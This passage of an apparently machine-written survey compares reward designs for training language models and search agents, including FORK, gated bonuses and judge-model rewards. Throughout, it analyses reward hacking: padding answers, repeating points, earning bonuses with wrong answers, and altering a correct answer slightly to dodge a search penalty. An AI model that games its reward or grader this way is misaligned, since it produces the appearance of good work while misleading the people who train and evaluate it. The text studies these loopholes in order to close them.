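With the first treatment, a single copy earns the bonus, and more copies keep raising F1 towards 0.67 because the model's two wrong critiques become a smaller share of the total. Merging copies removes this benefit, and counting them as surplus penalizes repetition.

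Standard token F1 already counts repeated words as surplus, and *A²Search* counts each matched reference only once. Repetition is harder to detect in free text, because a model can reword a point and the scorer has to recognise that both versions mean the same thing.

### Precision for long answers

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, deal with repetition by dividing credit among copies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give long answers to medical and science questions. Each question comes with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The standard reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, which is a form of recall.

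Their reward, FORK, adds precision. A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence and drops greetings and headings. It then marks which sentences help meet each criterion. The sentences marked for a criterion share one credit equally. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit across all criteria reaches a threshold, which the grading model sets for each answer. The grading model also checks whether each sentence is factually correct.

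Let *N<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if sentence *i* is necessary and *C<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if it is correct, and 0 otherwise. For an answer of *n* sentences with recall *R*, precision and the reward are

$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_iC_i, \qquad r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

This is the same weighted F-score that Tao and colleagues used for search agents, with *β* in place of *ω*. A *β* above 1 gives recall more weight.

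Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and one sentence meets a criterion. If the model adds a second sentence that makes the same point, each gets half a credit and both still count as necessary. With three such sentences, each gets a third of a credit and none counts, including the original. The drawback is that a point which takes three sentences to explain properly can also lose its credit, unless the grading model lowers the threshold.

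Padding also lowers this reward. If six of an answer's ten sentences are necessary and correct, and the answer meets 60% of the criteria by weight, its reward is 0.6 with *β* at 1. Adding ten more sentences, only one of them useful, might raise recall to 80%, but precision would fall to 7/20 and the reward to 0.49.

The table shows the results on medical questions. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and compared each with the original model's answer to the same question. Lengths are presumably in characters, since the limit was 2,000 tokens.

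| Reward in training | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the original model's answer | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Share of criteria met | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| The same, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference of a judge model | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, *β* = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

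The recall reward taught the model to meet more criteria, but its answers became almost four times as long and the judge nearly always preferred the original model's. (The paper's abstract gives this reward a win rate of 10.6%. In the results, that figure belongs to a method that adds new criteria during training.)

The two general criteria in the third row are that the answer is factually correct and that it has no needless content. They barely helped, probably because they are only two items in a long weighted sum. An answer that fails both can gain more than it loses by covering other criteria.

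F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, which makes it harder for a model to make up for an incomplete answer by being precise. When Ryu and colleagues rewarded the plain average of the two instead, the model could do this, and recall fell to 26.2% while precision was slightly higher, at 55.3%.

FORK reduces completeness a little. With *β* at 1, recall on the medical questions was 3.2 points lower than with the standard reward. Raising *β* to 1.25 closed this gap and still gave a precision of 49.0%. But on ResearchQA, a separate science benchmark, that setting gave a recall of 58.9%, compared with 64.4% for the standard reward.

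A true and useful sentence also counts as unnecessary if no criterion mentions it, much as a valid answer looks wrong if it is missing from the reference list. Judging necessity is the weakest part of the grading. The grading model's verdicts on necessity correlated at 0.53 with the majority view of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness.

The model might also learn to pack more into each sentence, since precision is calculated as a share of sentences. In a test with a simpler version of the reward, answers averaged 5,775 characters when the units were lines and 4,312 when they were sentences, which is weak evidence that larger units may leave more room for padding.

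The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One variant of FORK, with precision criteria written before training, beat the original model 20.7% of the time under the main instructions and 88.6% under another set. Ryu and colleagues didn't test the standard reward under the second set, so its win rate, 3.1% under the main instructions, might also have risen. The growth in length is easier to trust because measuring it doesn't require a judge.

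### Bonuses that depend on the answer

Some search agents get bonuses for how they search as well as credit for the answer. If the reward adds these together, an agent can get the bonuses even when its answer is wrong.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a self-published book, describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent trained on such a sum:

$$R=F_1+w_g\,\text{grounding}-w_c\,\text{cost}-w_r\,\text{redundancy}-w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

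Grounding measures how well the retrieved passages support the words of the answer. The three penalties are for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Each *w* is a weight.

The agent's average exact match on held-out questions fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, although the training reward was about 0.50. The agent was making about one query per question, and its grounding score was about 88%. At step 1,302, its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. After Verma doubled the limit, the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

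One chapter of the book calls this an F1 reward, but the run doesn't show that F1 alone misled the agent. An agent could keep its penalties low and its grounding high by searching once and copying a name from the results, right or wrong. Verma also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, which doesn't fit the figure of one query per question.

The repair was to multiply the extra terms by a *gate*, a number that grows with the F1 of the answer. If *B* is the grounding bonus minus the three penalties, the new reward is

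$$R=F_1+g(F_1)\,B, \qquad g(F_1)=\frac{F_1}{1+e^{-F_1}}$$

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.311 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.731 when F1 is 1, so an answer that shares no word with the reference gets no bonus. But a wrong answer can still get part of the bonus. If the reference is "Barack Obama", the answer "Michelle Obama" has an F1 of 0.5 and gets 43% of the bonus that a correct answer would get for the same behaviour.

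The gate also removes the penalties when F1 is 0. An agent that makes twenty repetitive searches and then gives a completely wrong answer earns 0, the same as one that gives such an answer after a single search.

A gradual gate has an advantage over an on-off switch because it lets bonuses and penalties affect training before the agent gives many fully correct answers. Verma prefers the gradual gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need this because it never differentiates the reward.

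If every answer in a group has an F1 of 0, the ungated sum trains the agent on its behaviour alone, and GRPO magnifies small differences in reward when it divides by the group's standard deviation, as it does with entity credit. The gate prevents this by making all those rewards zero, but then very hard questions give no training signal, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve. Verma suggests starting with supervised training or easier questions in that case.

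### How good is the evidence for gating?

Verma compared the gated reward with several alternatives. An agent trained on F1 alone made many useless searches and collapsed, and the run was stopped near step 600. An agent trained on the ungated sum did worse than the gated one but did not collapse this time, so the gate may not be what prevents collapse. The book gives no accuracy figures for these outcomes.

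Verma argues that F1 alone failed because it trains the agent in only one direction, and learning stops when the F1 reward stops varying. With several rewards, at least one usually still varies. A simpler explanation is that F1 does not penalize useless searches. The experiments that could distinguish between these explanations are incomplete. The run without the grounding bonus ran out of memory near step 618, the run without the search penalty paused near step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

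F1 alone doesn't always lead to useless searches either, since the plain F1 agent in Jayadas and colleagues' longest run learned to search less.

The book's accuracy figures are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the same gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma couldn't explain the difference. That difference is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%, so the fall is weak evidence of a real drop in accuracy unless both figures came from the same evaluation.

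In a cleaner test by Wang and colleagues, the model gets credit for its critiques only if it also picks the better response. They report an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks with this rule and 62.8% without it. But the seven scores they list for the model with the rule average 63.4%, so the gain is about 0.6 points instead of 2. The model without the rule did better on two of the seven benchmarks. In *LongTraceRL*, limiting partial credit to correct rollouts added about two points. Limiting credit this way seems to help in these settings, but not by much.

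### Penalizing searches only when the answer is correct

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, use a stricter gate to stop agents from making unnecessary searches. When they subtracted a fixed penalty for searching, the agent also skipped searches it needed. Its accuracy was lower than without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

Their reward is

$$R=F_1+[F_1=1]\,S$$

where the bracket is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *S* is zero or negative. To set *S*, they run each question several times with search turned off and several times with it on.

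- If at least two attempts without search are correct, the agent doesn't need to search. *S* is then −*αN*, where *N* is the number of searches and *α* is the size of the penalty.
- If none of the attempts without search is correct but some with search are, *S* penalizes only searches beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used.
- In all other cases, *S* is zero.

This gate withholds a penalty, whereas Verma's mainly withholds a bonus. An agent that gets the answer wrong loses no reward for searching, so it has no reason to search less on questions it can't yet answer.

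However, the agent can avoid the penalty by making a correct answer slightly wrong. If the reference has two words, adding one extra word lowers F1 from 1 to 0.8 but removes the search penalty, which raises the total reward whenever the penalty is more than 0.2. With a ten-word reference, the penalty only has to be more than about 0.05. Tang and colleagues don't report whether this happened. It might not show up in their accuracy figures, because the judge they use for testing would probably accept a correct name with an extra word.

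When every attempt in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their search penalties. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels *α*, just as it cancels the weight on entity credit, so even a tiny penalty strongly discourages unneeded searches. This may be one reason Tang and colleagues add the penalty only after training on F1 alone until the validation score stops improving.

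Their 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 45.8% on seven benchmarks with 1.13 searches per question. HiPRAG, an earlier method that also discourages unneeded searches, averaged 43.6% with 1.89. At 7 billion parameters, the new agent averaged 48.7% with 0.97 searches, and HiPRAG averaged 49.8% with 2.19. The larger agent was therefore about a point less accurate than HiPRAG but used less than half as many searches. The gap was much larger on Natural Questions, where it scored 47.8% and HiPRAG scored 56.0%.

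Switching the penalty on from the start lowered the smaller agent's accuracy to 40.9%. Deciding only once, before training, which questions need a search lowered it to 42.8%. Tang and colleagues didn't test the reward without the F1 = 1 condition, so it isn't clear how much that condition contributes. The method also needs extra rollouts for every question, with search turned off.

### Replacing word overlap with a judge

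Even with these changes, token F1 still compares words rather than meaning. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* compares token F1 with a reward from a judge model, which marks the agent's answer right or wrong given the question and the reference answer.

The F1 scores in that study include errors in both directions:

| Reference | Agent's answer | Token F1 | Correct? |
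|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0.67 | No |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 | No |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Second | 0 | Yes |
| 56000 | 56,000 | 0 | Yes |

(The last error comes from the implementation. The usual SQuAD normalisation deletes the comma, so the two numbers would match.)

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the live web, with either F1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite providing the reward. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers at test time. Over three runs with each reward, the agents trained with Flash-Lite did clearly better, but the paper shows this only as a curve and gives no number for the gain.

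The final agent averaged 71.1% on ten benchmarks, compared with 61.4% for the one trained on F1. Besides the judge, the final agent had a different training algorithm, better training questions and a rule that lets it recover from errors during testing. The recovery rule accounts for 1.2 points of the improvement, and the judge, algorithm and questions together account for the other 8.5.

A judge removes the credit for a wrong date or a merged name, and it can accept a correct answer in different words. But it scores each answer only 0 or 1, so groups in which every answer scores 0 return unless the training questions are of suitable difficulty.

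The judge also has to score every answer. With 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, 320 steps require up to about 164,000 judgments. Flash-Lite costs a fifth as much as the test judge, and the even cheaper GPT-5 Nano worked about as well. Scoring can also slow training. Comparing critiques and running the second reward model raised the time per step for Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model from 156 to 196 seconds, even though much of the scoring ran while the model was still generating text.

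### How a judge can be misled

Flash-Lite and the test judge agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. The researchers read the 28 disagreements and found that Flash-Lite was wrong in 15 of them. It had rejected 11 correct answers and accepted four wrong ones.

This check can't detect answers that both models misjudge, and two Gemini models may well make some of the same mistakes. A separate check of 100 of the test judge's verdicts found strong agreement with human readers, but a sample of that size could miss rare errors.

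A judge's rare errors matter more in training than in testing, because GRPO makes the kinds of answers it wrongly accepts more likely. An error rate measured before training may therefore not hold during it. This happened with Taveekitworachai and colleagues' judge after they simplified its instructions, and with the language model that Zhao and colleagues first used to detect entity mentions. A judge's instructions therefore need to specify how to treat hedges, lists and repetition.

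Judges are also more reliable when they can compare an answer with a reference. In Wang and colleagues' test on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged a critique without a reference, and between 80% and 94% of the time when it compared the critique with one written by a human. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 27% to between 73% and 78%. Short factual questions come with a reference answer, so they are among the easier cases for a judge.

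### The repairs side by side

The table includes fixes from earlier sections. Its last column lists weaknesses that researchers observed or that follow from the reward's formula.

| Reward | Incentive it leaves | Repair tested | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment or recall | Add candidates and text | Include precision (Wang and colleagues; Ryu and colleagues) | Repeated points can raise the score unless the scorer merges or discounts them |
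| Answer-set F1 | Add doubtful answers | Larger penalty for wrong answers (*A²Search*) | The agent may leave out valid second answers |
| Answer-set F1 | Leave out answers that are hard to find | Bonus for rare finds (Shi and colleagues) | Credit for searching can exceed credit for the answer |
| Token F1 | Give wrong answers that share words with the reference | Judge model (*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*) | The agent may find wrong answers that the judge accepts |
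| Token F1 | No penalty for failing to answer | Small penalty for not answering (Xu and colleagues) | The agent may finish with a poor guess |
| F1 plus behaviour bonuses | Collect bonuses with a wrong answer | Scale the bonuses by F1 (Verma) | Wrong answers that share words still get part of the bonus |
| F1 minus a search penalty | Skip necessary searches | Penalize only unneeded searches behind correct answers (Tang and colleagues) | A slightly wrong answer avoids the penalty |
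| Entity credit for wrong answers | Name many candidates while reasoning | Give the credit only to correct answers (*LongTraceRL*) | No signal when every answer is wrong |
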